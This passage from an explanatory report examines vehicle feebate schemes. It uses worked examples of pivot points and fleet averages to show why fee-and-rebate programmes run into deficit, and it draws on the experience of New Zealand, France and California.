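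The levy has become a very small tax. Figures in the Canada Revenue Agency's *Net excise tax assessed in dollars on fuel-inefficient vehicles (green levy)* imply that the agency assessed about $8.8 million in 2018–19 and $5.3 million in 2019–20. These amounts leave out what the border agency collects on imports, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier $30 million. The revenue agency's *Net excise tax assessed on fuel-inefficient vehicles (green levy)* still covers the levy for 2021–22, more than a decade after the rebate ended.

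## Why an improving fleet pushes the scheme into deficit

In Canada's scheme, cars could improve a lot inside the zero band without changing net revenue. With a straight-line feebate, every gram of improvement in the fleet average costs the government money unless officials move the pivot point.

### The second year of the example

The three-model example balanced in its first year at a pivot point of 143 g/km. Suppose that buyers again take a million cars in the second year, but 400,000 choose the cleanest model, 400,000 the middle one and only 200,000 the dirtiest. The fleet average falls to

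(400,000 × 110 + 400,000 × 140 + 200,000 × 180) ÷ 1,000,000 = 136 g/km

| Model | Cars sold | Pivot point still at 143 g/km | Pivot point reset to 136 g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 g/km | 400,000 | rebate of €660 | rebate of €520 |
| 140 g/km | 400,000 | rebate of €60 | fee of €80 |
| 180 g/km | 200,000 | fee of €740 | fee of €880 |
| Total fees | | €148 million | €208 million |
| Total rebates | | €288 million | €208 million |

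If officials leave the pivot point at 143, the government pays out €140 million more than it collects. Rebates cost €66 million more than in the first year, and fees bring in €74 million less. The balancing condition gives the same answer directly:

deficit = rate × cars sold × fall in the fleet average = 20 × 1,000,000 × 7 = €140 million

The reason the average falls doesn't affect the size of the deficit. If buyers chose the same models as in the first year, but each model emitted 7 grams less, the deficit would still be €140 million.

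For the same fall in average emissions, a higher rate produces a larger deficit. Doubling the rate to €40 per g/km would raise the deficit from a 7-gram fall to €280 million. The actual deficit would probably be larger, because a higher rate also makes average emissions fall further. Suppose that 4 of the 7 grams are a delayed response to the scheme, and that this response doubles with the rate. Average emissions would then fall by 11 grams and the deficit would be €440 million, more than three times the original.

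Deficits also add up. If average emissions fell by 7 grams every year and the pivot point never moved, the government would be €2.1 billion short after five years. Emissions normally fall more slowly. German and Meszler report that the average for new French cars fell by 1.2 percent a year between 2000 and 2007. In the example, that pace would cost the government about €34 million in the first year and about €500 million over five years.

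### Fees alone and rebates alone

The €140 million loss is the same wherever the pivot point is set. With a pivot point of 110 g/km, no car in the example qualifies for a rebate, and the government collects €660 million in the first year and €520 million in the second. With a pivot point of 180 g/km, no car is charged a fee, and the rebates cost €740 million in the first year and €880 million in the second.

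As cars get cleaner, revenue from fees can fall no lower than zero, but the rebate bill keeps growing until no car emits anything, when it would reach €3.6 billion a year.

A feebate can also reduce revenue from other taxes. Konjunkturinstitutet, a Swedish government institute for economic research, pointed out that Sweden's feebate encourages people to buy cars that also carry low vehicle and fuel taxes. This reduces the state's tax revenue from road traffic.

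### What makes the average fall

Technical progress is the easiest cause to foresee. German and Meszler suggest forecasting it from past rates of improvement or, where emission standards exist, from the rate the standards require. Governments usually publish standards years ahead, so a designer can allow for their effects in advance. For example, Konjunkturinstitutet expected the EU limits that tightened from 2021 to make manufacturers offer more plug-in cars and fewer petrol and diesel cars in Sweden, even without a feebate.

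The scheme will obviously shift buyers toward cars that earn rebates, but it is less obvious how large the shift will be or when it will happen. A well-set first pivot point already allows for the first year's response. The response then grows as manufacturers change their models and more people hear about the rebates.

The shift in purchases around the start date is also foreseeable. If buyers bring forward 30,000 purchases of the dirtiest model in the example to before the start date, and delay 30,000 purchases of the cleanest until after it, the first-year average is 140.9 g/km instead of 143, and the scheme loses €42 million. This shift happens only once. If officials mistake the lower average for lasting progress and reduce the pivot point to 140.9, they will collect a surplus of €42 million the next year, when buying returns to normal.

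Fuel prices are much harder to predict, and their effect can reverse. They peaked in 2008, the first year of France's feebate, when the average emissions of new French cars fell by about 6 percent. Fuel prices peaked across the EU that year, but the EU average fell by only 3.1 percent, so German and Meszler attribute the French drop mainly to the feebate. By this comparison, though, about half of the drop might have happened without it.

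Recessions are as hard to predict as fuel prices, and they can either reduce or increase the deficit. Irish car sales fell by 19 percent in 2008–2009. If sales of all three models in the example fell by that much in the second year, the deficit would shrink from €140 million to €113 million, because the government would lose money on fewer cars. But if a recession also leads people to buy smaller cars, the average falls and the deficit grows.

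### New Zealand's forecast

Several of these causes occurred together in New Zealand. Its feebate, the Clean Car Discount, began paying rebates on electric cars and plug-in hybrids in July 2021. In April 2022 it added charges on vehicles that emitted 192 g/km or more, and extended the rebates to all vehicles at or below 146 g/km. The government wanted the scheme to balance over ten years and gave it a repayable grant of about NZ$300 million to cover early shortfalls.

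By the end of 2022, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2023), the scheme had paid NZ$312 million in rebates and collected NZ$108 million in charges. Part of that gap arose because rebates started nine months before charges. But the gap kept widening after charges began. NZ Herald put the monthly deficit at just over NZ$1 million in April 2022, NZ$2 million in May and just under NZ$5 million in June.

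Vehicles entering the country in 2022 emitted 14.4 percent less on average than those entering in a twelve-month period before the scheme. Average emissions had fallen by only 1.9 percent a year over the previous five years, so a forecast based on that trend would have greatly underestimated the drop.

The New Zealand Ministry of Transport had expected rapid change, but the number of vehicles qualifying for rebates grew even faster than forecast. A January 2023 briefing to the minister, published in the ministry's *Proactive Release* (2023), reported that the number had already reached the level expected for about 2027. Revenue from charges was in line with the forecast, so almost all of the error came from rebates.

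The briefing listed four causes without estimating how much each contributed:

- the discount itself
- publicity around the government's first plan for cutting emissions
- a rise in the petrol price from about NZ$2 to NZ$3 a litre in a year
- cheaper electric models, after the Chinese manufacturer BYD entered the market and the lowest price of a new five-seat electric car dropped from NZ$65,000 to NZ$55,490

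Nobody could have been expected to forecast the petrol price, but the arrival of cheaper models was easier to predict because importers plan their orders well ahead. Using importers' estimates for 2023, the ministry correctly concluded that the high demand would continue.

Officials were also slow to see how fast the scheme was spending money. Between August and October 2022, the transport agency took about 20 days to process a rebate application, which held down the monthly payment totals. It then cut the time to seven days, and payments jumped in November.

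The surge that drained the fund was good for the climate. The transport minister, Michael Wood, told RNZ (2023) that the scheme was bringing in electric vehicles "we did not expect until 2027". The government tightened the thresholds and cut most rebates from July 2023, but the scheme ended that December, too soon to show whether the new settings would have balanced fees and rebates. The final accounts from the transport agency, NZTA, in *The Clean Car Discount ended on 31 December 2023*, show NZ$617.2 million in rebates and NZ$297.4 million in fees.

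### When most new cars are electric

Electric cars take the process to its limit. Suppose that a share x of new cars emits nothing and the rest emit 120 g/km. The fleet average, and so the neutral pivot point, is

x × 0 + (1 − x) × 120 = 120(1 − x)

At a rate of €20 per g/km, the rebate on each electric car is €2,400 × (1 − x), and the fee on each petrol car is €2,400 × x. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government instead keeps the rebate at its starting level of €2,160.

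| Electric share | Neutral pivot point | Rebate | Fee | Fee needed to keep the rebate at €2,160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 g/km | €2,160 | €240 | €240 |
| 50% | 60 g/km | €1,200 | €1,200 | €2,160 |
| 80% | 24 g/km | €480 | €1,920 | €8,640 |
| 90% | 12 g/km | €240 | €2,160 | €19,440 |

If officials keep resetting the pivot point, the scheme balances whatever share of cars is electric. The combined fee and rebate still make a €2,400 difference between a petrol car and an electric one, so the incentive to choose electric stays as strong. As the electric share grows, however, more of that difference comes from the fee and less from the rebate. When 90 percent of cars are electric, nine electric car buyers share the fee that one petrol buyer pays.

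To hold the rebate at a fixed amount R, the government has to raise the fee. Rebates cost R × x per car sold, and fees must bring in the same amount from the remaining share, 1 − x, so

fee = R × x ÷ (1 − x)

At an electric share of 80 percent, there are four electric cars for every petrol car, so the fee must be four times the rebate. At 90 percent, it must be nine times the rebate. The gap between the two cars would then be €21,600, or €180 per g/km instead of €20. Hardly anyone would buy a petrol car at that price, so the electric share would rise again and the fee would have to rise with it.

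Resetting the pivot point can therefore keep the fund balanced, but not the rebates generous. Small rebates are a problem if the last people to switch are those who most need help with the price, as Ramji and colleagues expect in their model of an American feebate. In the model, every new car is electric by 2035, and the rebate stays at $3,750 or more throughout because fewer people get it. Half of electric-car buyers receive a rebate in 2024, but only 15 percent do from 2032. At an electric share of 80 percent, limiting the rebate to 15 percent of electric-car buyers cuts the fee needed to balance the fund from four times the rebate to 0.6 times, or $2,250 for a $3,750 rebate. The other 85 percent get no rebate, though they still avoid the fee.

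Even then, there are no petrol cars left to charge in 2035, so any rebates that year have to come from earlier surpluses. In one version of the model, the scheme pays $7,500 to some buyers and its pivot point is tied to the federal emission limits adopted in 2024. The scheme runs a surplus until 2030, breaks even in 2031 and loses money after that. Ramji and colleagues suggest slightly higher fees from 2032 to 2034 to close the gap.

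### Whether deficits are inevitable

France's feebate lost money at first, but the government revised its pivot point periodically and eventually made a surplus. Ramji, Sperling and Fulton (2024) cite this example in *Sustainable Market Incentives* to answer some critics' argument that a successful feebate must go bankrupt because more electric cars mean less money from fees. The example shows that a government can get out of deficit, but it is weaker evidence that resets alone are enough, because France had also narrowed its rebates. By 2021, rebates went to cars with emissions close to zero, while fees started at 133 g/km.

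If average emissions fall by 7 grams and officials have lowered the pivot point by 7 grams in anticipation, the improvement costs the government nothing. If they expected a fall of only 5 grams and lowered the pivot point by that much, the other 2 grams leave a deficit of €40 million. The same forecast can instead produce a surplus if petrol gets cheaper and buyers return to larger cars. The ITF treats frequent adjustment as part of the definition of a pivot point.

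A single-year deficit can also be planned. Suppose officials expect average emissions of 143, 136 and 129 g/km over three years and fix the pivot point at 136 g/km for the whole period. The government gains €140 million in the first year, breaks even in the second and loses €140 million in the third.

A scheme can also run a deficit in its early years and recover the money later. *Designing a Self-Financing Incentive Program for Zero-Emission Trucks in California* (Dhole, Ramji and colleagues, 2025) proposes charging diesel trucks to pay for rebates on electric and hydrogen trucks. The largest rebate falls from $277,000 in 2026 to about $40,000 in 2035, as the new trucks become cheaper. In a version that raises the same revenue every year, the programme runs short by $740 million between 2026 and 2029 and recovers it from 2030.

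The paper also compares a fee on new diesel trucks with an annual fee on every diesel truck in use. New diesel sales shrink quickly, but old trucks stay on the road for years. With flat fees that balance over the whole programme, annual revenue from the fee on new trucks falls by half, from about $475 million to $236 million, while revenue from the annual fee falls by a quarter, from $364 million to $274 million. The group of fee payers therefore shrinks partly because the fee is charged only at the point of sale.

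These plans rely on forecasts of truck prices and sales that could easily be wrong, so any scheme is likely to run some unplanned deficits. Their size depends on how quickly officials respond. In New Zealand, the surge in 2022 was largely unforeseen, but by January 2023 the ministry knew the fund would soon run out, and the new settings could not take effect until July. On its forecasts for 2023, each month under the old settings would cost roughly NZ$19 million to NZ$25 million.

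## France: deficits and repeated resets

France started its bonus-malus in December 2007 and has moved the thresholds many times since. By the end of 2012 the bonuses had cost nearly €1.5 billion more than the malus had raised. The government brought the two close to balance in 2014, and the malus has since grown into a tax that about half of new-car buyers pay.

### The schedule of 2008

Mariton's *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation des effets économiques du bonus-malus écologique* (2009) reviewed the scheme's first year for the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The table combines the schedule with Mariton's figures on what people bought.

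| Emissions (g/km) | Payment | Share of 2007 sales | Share of 2008 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | bonus of €5,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 61–100 | bonus of €1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 101–120 | bonus of €700 | 20.0% | 35.5% |
| 121–130 | bonus of €200 | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 131–160 | nothing | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| 161–165 | malus of €200 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 166–200 | malus of €750 | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| 201–250 | malus of €1,600 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
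| over 250 | malus of €2,600 | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Like Canada's scheme, France's had steps and a zero band, but the band covered only 45 percent of 2007 sales, so more than half of buyers could expect to receive a rebate or pay a fee. Some steps were large. Buyers received €500 more for a car rated at 120 g/km than for one at 121, and paid €550 more for a car at 166 g/km than for one at 165.

The original rules already included two resets. All the thresholds except the one at 60 g/km would drop by 5 g/km in 2010 and by another 5 in 2012, so the malus would start at 156 g/km and then at 151. The government wanted these cuts to keep up with technical progress and maintain enough malus revenue to pay for the bonus, according to *Bonus-malus automobile* (Kessler, Morvillier and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Paris-based Institute for Climate Economics.

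Average emissions had been falling by 1 to 2 g/km a year, so lowering the thresholds by an average of 2.5 g/km a year looked sufficient. Average emissions then fell from 149 g/km in 2007 to 140 g/km in 2008.

### The first-year forecast

The 2008 budget forecast €483 million of malus revenue and the same amount of spending. In October 2008 the government cut the revenue forecast to €283 million, but it collected only €225 million that year. It spent €439 million, leaving a deficit of €214 million.

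Mariton doesn't explain how officials arrived at the original figure, but the market shares can be used to check it. The first two columns of figures below are not from Mariton. They were calculated by applying the 2008 schedule to the cars people bought in each year, about 2.06 million in 2007 and 2.05 million in 2008.

| | Applied to 2007 sales | Applied to 2008 sales | Budget forecast for 2008 | Cash in 2008 |
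|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malus | €480 million (€233 per car) | €255 million (€124 per car) | €483 million | €225 million |
| Bonus | €332 million (€161 per car) | €548 million (€267 per car) | €456 million | €428 million |

The bonus row leaves out a €300 supplement for buyers who scrapped a car more than 15 years old. Officials budgeted €27 million for the supplement and spent €11 million.

The malus forecast almost exactly matches what the schedule would have raised if nobody had changed their choice of car. The 2006 shares give a similar result, about €245 per car. This suggests that officials ignored the shift away from taxed cars that the malus was meant to cause, though other assumptions could produce the same total.

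Officials seem to have expected some response on the bonus side. They forecast €456 million in bonuses, well above the €332 million that bonuses would have cost on 2007 sales. The share of cars that paid the malus fell from 24 to 14 percent, but officials may have assumed that the extra buyers of cleaner cars would come from the zero band, which would have left malus revenue unchanged.

Lower malus revenue and higher bonus payments contributed almost equally to the deficit. Between the 2007 and 2008 sales, malus revenue fell by €108 per car and bonus payments rose by €107. Nearly all of the increase in bonus payments went to cars in the 101–120 g/km bracket. A straight-line feebate with a rate of about €24 per g/km would lose the same €215 per car if average emissions fell by 9 g/km.

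High fuel prices in early 2008 probably contributed to the shift towards low-emission cars. But Mariton notes that buyers moved even further in that direction in late 2008 and early 2009, after fuel prices had collapsed. By then the recession was also pushing people towards smaller, cheaper models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the bonus-malus.

### Late payments

The cash figures understate the first year's cost. Based on 2008 sales, bonuses exceeded the malus by about €293 million, roughly €80 million more than the deficit in the accounts. Much of the difference probably comes from bonuses that the government owed in 2008 but paid in 2009.

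According to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, about 917,000 of the cars sold in 2008 earned a bonus. The market shares imply an average bonus of about €595, so the money spent in 2008 would have covered only about 717,000 cars. The state was slow to reimburse dealers, who gave customers the bonus and then claimed it back. In *Question écrite n° 26807*, the deputy Nicolas complained to the budget minister that some dealers had begun to refuse the bonus, citing late payment.

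The bonus took effect as soon as the government announced it, on 5 December 2007, and the malus followed on 1 January 2008. This gap was much shorter than New Zealand's nine months.

As in New Zealand, slow bonus payments also make a deficit harder to notice, because the bonuses paid in a given month are for older sales than the malus charges collected that month.

### An account that could run a deficit

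The government could carry on paying because it had chosen a *compte de concours financiers*, a budget account for state loans and advances, which can run a deficit. A scheme in which fees pay for rebates would normally use an earmarked account, a *compte d'affectation spéciale*. Under French budget law, spending from an earmarked account can't exceed its revenue during the year, except in the first three months after its creation.

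The minister told the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, that this type was better suited to erratic revenue that arrived at different times from the spending. Mariton found the choice surprising, because nobody was borrowing anything. The state advanced money to a public agency, which gave it to car buyers, and the money was never repaid.

In practice, the account could run a deficit, which the treasury financed. This let the government pay every bonus in 2008, when an earmarked account would have forced it to find extra money or cut payments mid-year. But it also removed the pressure to reset the thresholds quickly.

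The government wanted the bonus-malus to balance because it had promised not to raise the overall level of taxation. Mariton argues that a balanced scheme would still break that promise. The malus is a tax and the bonus is a subsidy, so taxes rise even if every euro goes back to car buyers. This is correct in accounting terms, though drivers as a group would be no worse off.

Nobody was clearly in charge of the balance. A directorate of the budget ministry released the money, the head of energy and climate at the ecology ministry was responsible for the spending programmes, and the agency that paid the bonuses had originally dealt with farm restructuring. Mariton wanted a single ministry to run at least the bonus half.

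### No reset in 2009

The government left the thresholds unchanged in 2009, although it already expected a loss. Replying to Tian's *Question écrite n° 28293* in February 2009, the ecology ministry forecast €328 million in malus revenue and €473 million in bonuses. It preferred not to change the thresholds or amounts so that buyers and manufacturers would have clear and stable rules. The budget had allowed for a deficit of €161 million.

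A scrappage premium then increased the loss. To support the car industry through the recession, the government offered €1,000 to anyone who scrapped a car more than ten years old and bought a new one that emitted no more than 160 g/km. The premium had its own budget, but none of the qualifying cars paid the malus and many earned a bonus. In the first half of 2009, 54.2 percent of new cars earned a bonus and only 10.3 percent paid the malus.

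In September 2009 Mariton reported a revised estimate of €220 million for the year's deficit. In May 2010 the ecology ministry put it at about €615 million in its reply to Joissains-Masini's *Question écrite n° 47783*.

The half-year shares already implied a loss much larger than €220 million. If the average bonus and average malus stayed at their 2008 levels and the second half of the year matched the first, the scheme would lose about €520 million, before counting any bonuses left over from 2008.

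The ministry's reply does not break down the €615 million. The figure may include the scrapping premium, since it is close to the sum of Mariton's €220 million and the €390 million that officials expected the premium to cost. But the half-year shares suggest that the bonus-malus alone could have lost most of the €615 million.

### The resets of 2010 and 2011

The government made the planned 5 g/km cut in January 2010 and brought the next one forward from 2012 to 2011. It also reduced the two most common bonuses, from €700 to €500 and from €200 to €100.

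The combined effect was severe for cars near a threshold. A car rated at 118 g/km earned €700 in 2009 but €100 in 2010, because it had dropped into a lower bracket and that bracket's bonus had halved. A car at 128 g/km lost its €200 bonus, and a car at 158 g/km moved from the zero band into the malus.

Even so, the two resets together lowered the thresholds by 10 g/km, while average emissions fell by 18, from 149 g/km at the end of 2007 to 131 at the end of 2009. Cutting the bonuses made up for part of the difference, but the scheme kept losing money. If the official figures are comparable, the deficits from 2010 to 2012 total around €670 million.

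Mariton blamed the five-year timetable for the poor calibration and proposed revising the bonus every year. He also argued that a bonus-malus couldn't be both effective and balanced, because a malus is meant to discourage purchases and so can't keep funding a popular bonus. In his view, the only way to balance the scheme was to raise the malus to match the cost of the bonus, which the promise on taxes ruled out.

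Mariton's argument leaves out the other way to balance the scheme, which is to pay smaller bonuses or pay them to fewer people. France had started to do both within months of his report, and he himself wanted to restrict the bonus to buyers who scrapped an old car. His argument is stronger as a warning about politics, since every method of restoring the balance takes money from people who expected to receive or keep it.

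### Who could change what

The malus is part of the tax code, so Parliament must vote to change it, normally in the annual budget. The government sets the bonus by decree and can change it at any time. The two can therefore change at different times. In August 2012, to help the car industry, the government raised the maximum bonus for an electric car from €5,000 to €7,000 and increased the bonuses for hybrids and efficient combustion cars. The higher malus that would help pay for this took effect at the start of 2013.

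Parliament's decisions on the malus can be slow to take effect. In the 2009 budget it let families subtract 20 g/km from a car's rating for each child from the third onwards, which works like a more lenient threshold for large families. For a family with three children, a car rated at 180 g/km counts as 160 g/km, which saved €750 at the time. Families had to pay the malus first and then claim a refund. The government didn't issue the decree until June 2009, and in September there was still no claim form, so nobody had received a refund.

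Kessler and colleagues found that deputies also vote on proposed malus scales without receiving any estimate of how they would affect emissions. The researchers built a public model to show that such an estimate was possible. Using it, they estimated that the scales planned up to 2023 would cut the average emissions of new cars by 14 percent by 2025, compared with the 28 percent cut implied by the national climate strategy.

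### Another bad forecast, then balance

By 2013 the scheme had moved to an earmarked account, which has to balance, but the forecasts did not improve. At the end of 2012, officials expected a deficit of €50 million for 2013, and the state covered it in advance with a subsidy. By autumn 2013, the forecast showed a further deficit of €101 million to €112 million, according to a budget report of the Assemblée nationale.

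The mistake was similar to the one in 2008. In the first half of 2013, registrations of cars with a bonus rose 51 percent from a year earlier, while registrations of cars subject to the malus fell by an average of 42 percent. A later budget report of the Assemblée nationale attributes the error partly to lower total sales but mainly to a different mix of cars from the one officials had assumed. Average emissions fell almost 7 g/km in 2013.

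Officials calculated that without any changes the scheme could lose €340 million in 2014. This time they acted on both halves within three months:

- From November 2013, combustion cars had to emit no more than 90 g/km to earn a bonus, which was now only €150. The maximum bonus for an electric car fell from €7,000 to €6,300.
- From January 2014, the malus started at 131 g/km instead of 136, and the highest malus rose from €6,000 to €8,000.

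Most of the adjustment came from lower bonus payments. According to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, changes to the bonus accounted for €250 million and changes to the malus for €90 million.

The government had also changed its forecasting method. In an answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, it explained that it now used price elasticities to estimate how much each increase in the malus would reduce the number of cars subject to it. The 2008 malus forecast appears to have omitted this step.

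The first results were close to the forecast. In the first half of 2014, the scheme paid €141.5 million in bonuses and collected €112.5 million from the malus. It covered the gap from the €51.9 million in the account at the start of the year, and officials expected the full year to balance without a subsidy.

The better method probably helped, but the forecast had also become easier. About 75 percent of the cars sold in the first half of 2014 were in the zero band, compared with 41 percent in 2008. The government had balanced its scheme partly by making it irrelevant to most buyers. This left fewer cars whose sales could unbalance it, but had the same drawback as Canada's wide zero band.

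In 2015 the government ended the bonus for ordinary combustion cars and kept it for electric cars and hybrids. It also began measuring the scheme's performance by the average emissions of new cars. The old indicators were the shares of cars that qualified for a bonus or were charged the malus, and the Cour des comptes had criticised them because they didn't produce reliable forecasts. Average emissions are a better measure of environmental progress but, in a scheme with brackets, a worse guide to the balance between malus revenue and bonus payments.

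### From four malus amounts to one for every gram

The 2008 malus had four possible amounts, while the current one has a separate amount for each gram per kilometre of emissions, up to a maximum. The *Projet de loi de finances pour 2025* sets out a scale for 2027 that starts at €50 for a car rated at 103 g/km and rises to €75 at 104, €100 at 105 and €540 at 120.

This largely solves the problem of near misses. After the first €50, each extra gram up to 122 g/km adds between €10 and €110.

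France's malus rises much more steeply at higher emissions. Service-Public, the government's information site, gives the malus as €50 at 113 g/km, €1,074 at 136 and €70,000 above 192 in *Automobile malus fee increases as of March 1, 2025* (2025). Each additional gram adds about €45 on average between 113 and 136 g/km, and about €1,200 between 136 and 193. One car at the top of the scale pays as much as 1,400 cars at the bottom, so the fleet's average emissions are a poor guide to how much the malus will raise.

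The next table shows how the share of cars charged a malus has grown. The figures for 2014, 2025 and 2026 cover only the first half of the year, and the 2025 and 2026 figures include cars charged only a separate malus on heavy vehicles.

| Year | Malus starts at | Highest malus | Share of new cars that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 161 g/km | €2,600 | 13.9% |
| 2014 | 131 g/km | €8,000 | 17.6% |
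| 2025 (from March) | 113 g/km | €70,000 | 48.3% |
| 2026 | 108 g/km | €80,000 | 51% |
| 2027 | 103 g/km | – | – |

The thresholds have tightened more than the table suggests, because the official test has changed and the new one gives higher readings for the same car. In 2021 the malus started at 133 g/km on the new test, which Kessler and colleagues put at 110 g/km on the old one.

Parliament set the thresholds for 2025, 2026 and 2027 in the 2025 budget, and an amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale confirms those for 2026 and 2027. The thresholds now fall by 5 g/km a year, twice as fast as originally planned. A buyer of a car rated at 115 g/km paid no CO2 malus in February 2025 but would pay €310 in 2027.

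The government had earlier planned stricter thresholds of 106 g/km in 2026 and 99 g/km in 2027, according to The Connexion's *How France’s vehicle maluses work and what changes are planned*.

Setting the scales for several years at once gives manufacturers the notice that the government valued in 2009, but a future Parliament can still change them. In October 2026 the car-services federation Mobilians asked for a three-year freeze, according to Caradisiac's *Le syndicat des services automobiles, Mobilians, demande la « fin de l'escalade fiscale »* (2026). In November, deputies voted to abolish the malus during the debate on the 2027 budget, but the amendment has little chance of becoming law, according to Caradisiac's *Les députés ont voté la suppression du malus écologique* (2026). As of late November, the stricter 2027 scale was still law.

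### Whether it is still a feebate

The malus no longer pays for the bonus. By 2024 the government was financing aid for clean vehicles from an ordinary budget programme for energy and climate, much as Mariton had proposed in 2009. A report by the Sénat, the upper house, describes another massive overspend on that aid in 2024, so separating the bonus from the malus had evidently not made the cost of the bonus easier to predict.

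The government then cut the budget for clean-vehicle aid to a quarter of its previous level in 2025. The reduced budget was too small, and a later Sénat report describes how the government had to improvise by moving the bonus off the state budget mid-year.

Malus revenue, by contrast, rose. Emme (2026), in *Malus automobile*, reports that the CO2 and weight maluses raised €867.6 million in 2025 and €523.4 million in the first half of 2026, and that the 2026 total could pass €1 billion. Revenue in that half-year was 29 percent higher than a year earlier, even though electric cars, which paid neither malus, made up 29 percent of the market. Lower thresholds, higher amounts and the tax on weight more than offset the revenue lost as cars became cleaner.

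A car buyer still faces something like a feebate, with a subsidy for some electric cars and a tax on many petrol and diesel cars, but the treasury treats the two separately. No pivot point links them, and lowering the malus threshold adds no money to a fund for bonuses. Officials no longer need to forecast the fleet average to keep the scheme solvent, but drivers have lost the assurance that the tax revenue will be returned to them.

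This change has a case on environmental grounds. IPP found that the malus seems to reduce the average emissions of new cars more effectively than the bonus. As in Sweden, lost energy taxes add to the cost of the bonus. Since the richest households buy the most electric cars and respond least to prices, IPP's results support aid for people on low incomes over a bonus for everyone.

These findings support relying more on the malus, but they don't show where it should start. IPP's data predate the cuts of 2025 and 2026, which brought many more fairly efficient petrol cars into the malus. A buyer choosing between two of those cars may respond differently from one considering a large SUV.

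## California's proposals and their rules for staying in balance

California came close to adopting a feebate in 1990 and again in 2007. Its legislators and researchers have since proposed several ways to keep one in balance, including a reserve fund and a pivot point that follows federal standards.

### DRIVE+ and its reserve account

State senator Gary Hart introduced the DRIVE+ bill in 1990 as Senate Bill 1905. It covered smog-forming pollutants as well as carbon dioxide. Dealers would have sent the fees to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which would have paid rebates directly to buyers. Bunch and colleagues give the rates in the 1993 version of the bill:

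| Pollutant | Rate per g/mile |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | $2,200 |
| Hydrocarbons | $1,925 |
| Particulates | $586 |
| Carbon monoxide | $220 |
| Carbon dioxide | $2.50 |

A feebate like this can still have a single pivot point, measured in dollars. A car's total is the sum of its emissions, each multiplied by its rate, and the pivot point is the average total for all new cars.

At these rates, changes in smog rules could upset the balance more than changes in fuel economy. If a stricter rule cut average nitrogen oxide emissions by a tenth of a gram per mile, the average total would fall by $220, the same amount as from an 88-gram cut in carbon dioxide. If the pivot point stayed the same, the fund would then lose an average of $220 per new car, or $330 million a year on sales of 1.5 million.

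The bill created a fund with a reserve account to keep the scheme revenue-neutral when sales fluctuated. A reserve works well for temporary swings, such as those caused by a year of expensive petrol. If average emissions fall permanently, it can only cover the shortfall until the pivot point is moved.

The legislature passed the 1990 bill easily, but Governor George Deukmejian vetoed it. According to Ramji and colleagues, he thought the state couldn't enforce it because the federal government controlled fuel-economy standards. Maryland enacted a feebate in 1991 but never put it into effect, largely because the US Department of Transportation raised the same objection. Hart's bill originally had six vehicle classes, but the 1992 version had only one. None of the versions introduced from 1991 to 1993 passed.

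### AB 493 and its caps

Assemblyman Ira Ruskin's Assembly Bill 493, which failed narrowly in 2007, covered only greenhouse gases. Fees and rebates could each have reached $2,500, and a zero band would have exempted the roughly 25 percent of vehicles closest to average.

The fee also couldn't exceed the sales tax on the vehicle. This would have made the scheme harder to balance, because rebates had no such limit. At a sales tax of 8 percent, the buyer of a $20,000 truck would have paid at most $1,600, no matter how much the truck emitted, while the buyer of a clean car at the same price could have received $2,500. To make up for the lost revenue, officials would have had to charge fees on more vehicles or pay smaller rebates.

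The bill divided the work among the Air Resources Board, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Board of Equalization, a state tax agency. The Board of Equalization would have managed the fund, at a cost of about $1 million a year, and would probably have been the first to notice a deficit, but the Air Resources Board had the emissions expertise needed to correct it. As France found, a scheme with several managers can end up with nobody responsible for its balance.

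Bunch and colleagues mention no formula or timetable for moving the pivot point in their summaries of the two California bills. By contrast, Ramji and colleagues report that a 2004 Rhode Island bill set an initial pivot point of 0.78 pounds of CO2 per mile (about 354 g/mile) and a rate of $2,400 per pound (about $5.30 per gram), with annual revisions.

### The University of California study

California's 2006 climate law led the Air Resources Board to plan a feebate as a fallback in case the state could not enforce the emission standards it had adopted for cars. Enforcing them required permission from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had refused it. The board commissioned a University of California study, which Bunch and colleagues began in February 2009. The EPA granted permission that June, so the researchers mainly examined what a feebate would add to emission standards.

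Their model has two levels. The upper level simulates manufacturers, who can add fuel-saving technology when they redesign a car, typically every five years, or change prices to sell more of their cleaner cars. It assumes buyers count only the first three years of fuel savings. The lower level takes the resulting cars and simulates which ones California households buy, new or used.

The main runs used a rate of $20 per g/mile, similar to European rates. The researchers also calculated the rate that various harms would justify. For each extra 0.01 gallons burned per mile, they added $1,285 for the fuel costs that buyers ignore, $470 for climate damage at $50 per tonne of CO2, and $350 for the cost of relying on imported oil. The total equals about $24 per g/mile, of which about 60 percent corrects for buyers' short-sightedness and less than a quarter is for climate damage.

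The model adjusts its pivot points by trial and error until fees and rebates balance. The pivot points can change every year, but the researchers required balance only over the life of the programme, from 2011 to 2025. They estimated that administration would cost $4.6 million to $6.5 million a year.

Fees also had to cover the rebates on zero-emission vehicles, which noticeably lower the pivot point. The study assumed that Californians would buy 31,000 battery and fuel-cell cars in 2020, out of 1.7 million new vehicles. With a single pivot point of 230 g/mile, each of these cars would earn a $4,600 rebate, for a total of $143 million. To pay for that, the pivot point would have to be about 4 g/mile below the average emissions of all the other vehicles.

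The pivot point would also have to fall quickly. The researchers expected that if federal standards kept tightening by 2 percent a year after 2016, the average emissions of new California vehicles would fall by about 6 g/mile a year even without a feebate, from 303 g/mile in 2011 to 215 in 2025. A pivot point left at 303 g/mile would cost the state $1,760 per vehicle by 2025, or about $3 billion a year.

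The model can rerun a year's sales with assumed fuel prices and standards, which officials can't do. The study is therefore good evidence that neutral pivot points exist, but not that officials could find them in time.

The researchers also tested whether a feebate could replace stricter standards after 2016. To match standards that tightened by 2 percent a year, the rate would have to rise from $5 per g/mile in 2017 to $40 in 2025.

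### Comparing three kinds of pivot point

Bunch and colleagues compared a single pivot point, separate pivot points for cars and light trucks, and pivot points that vary with a vehicle's size, each with a rate of $20 per g/mile. In the table, the emission cuts are for 2020 and the market shares are averages for 2011 to 2025. "Mainstream" excludes luxury brands such as Cadillac and Acura.

| | No feebate | Size-based | Cars and trucks separate | Single |
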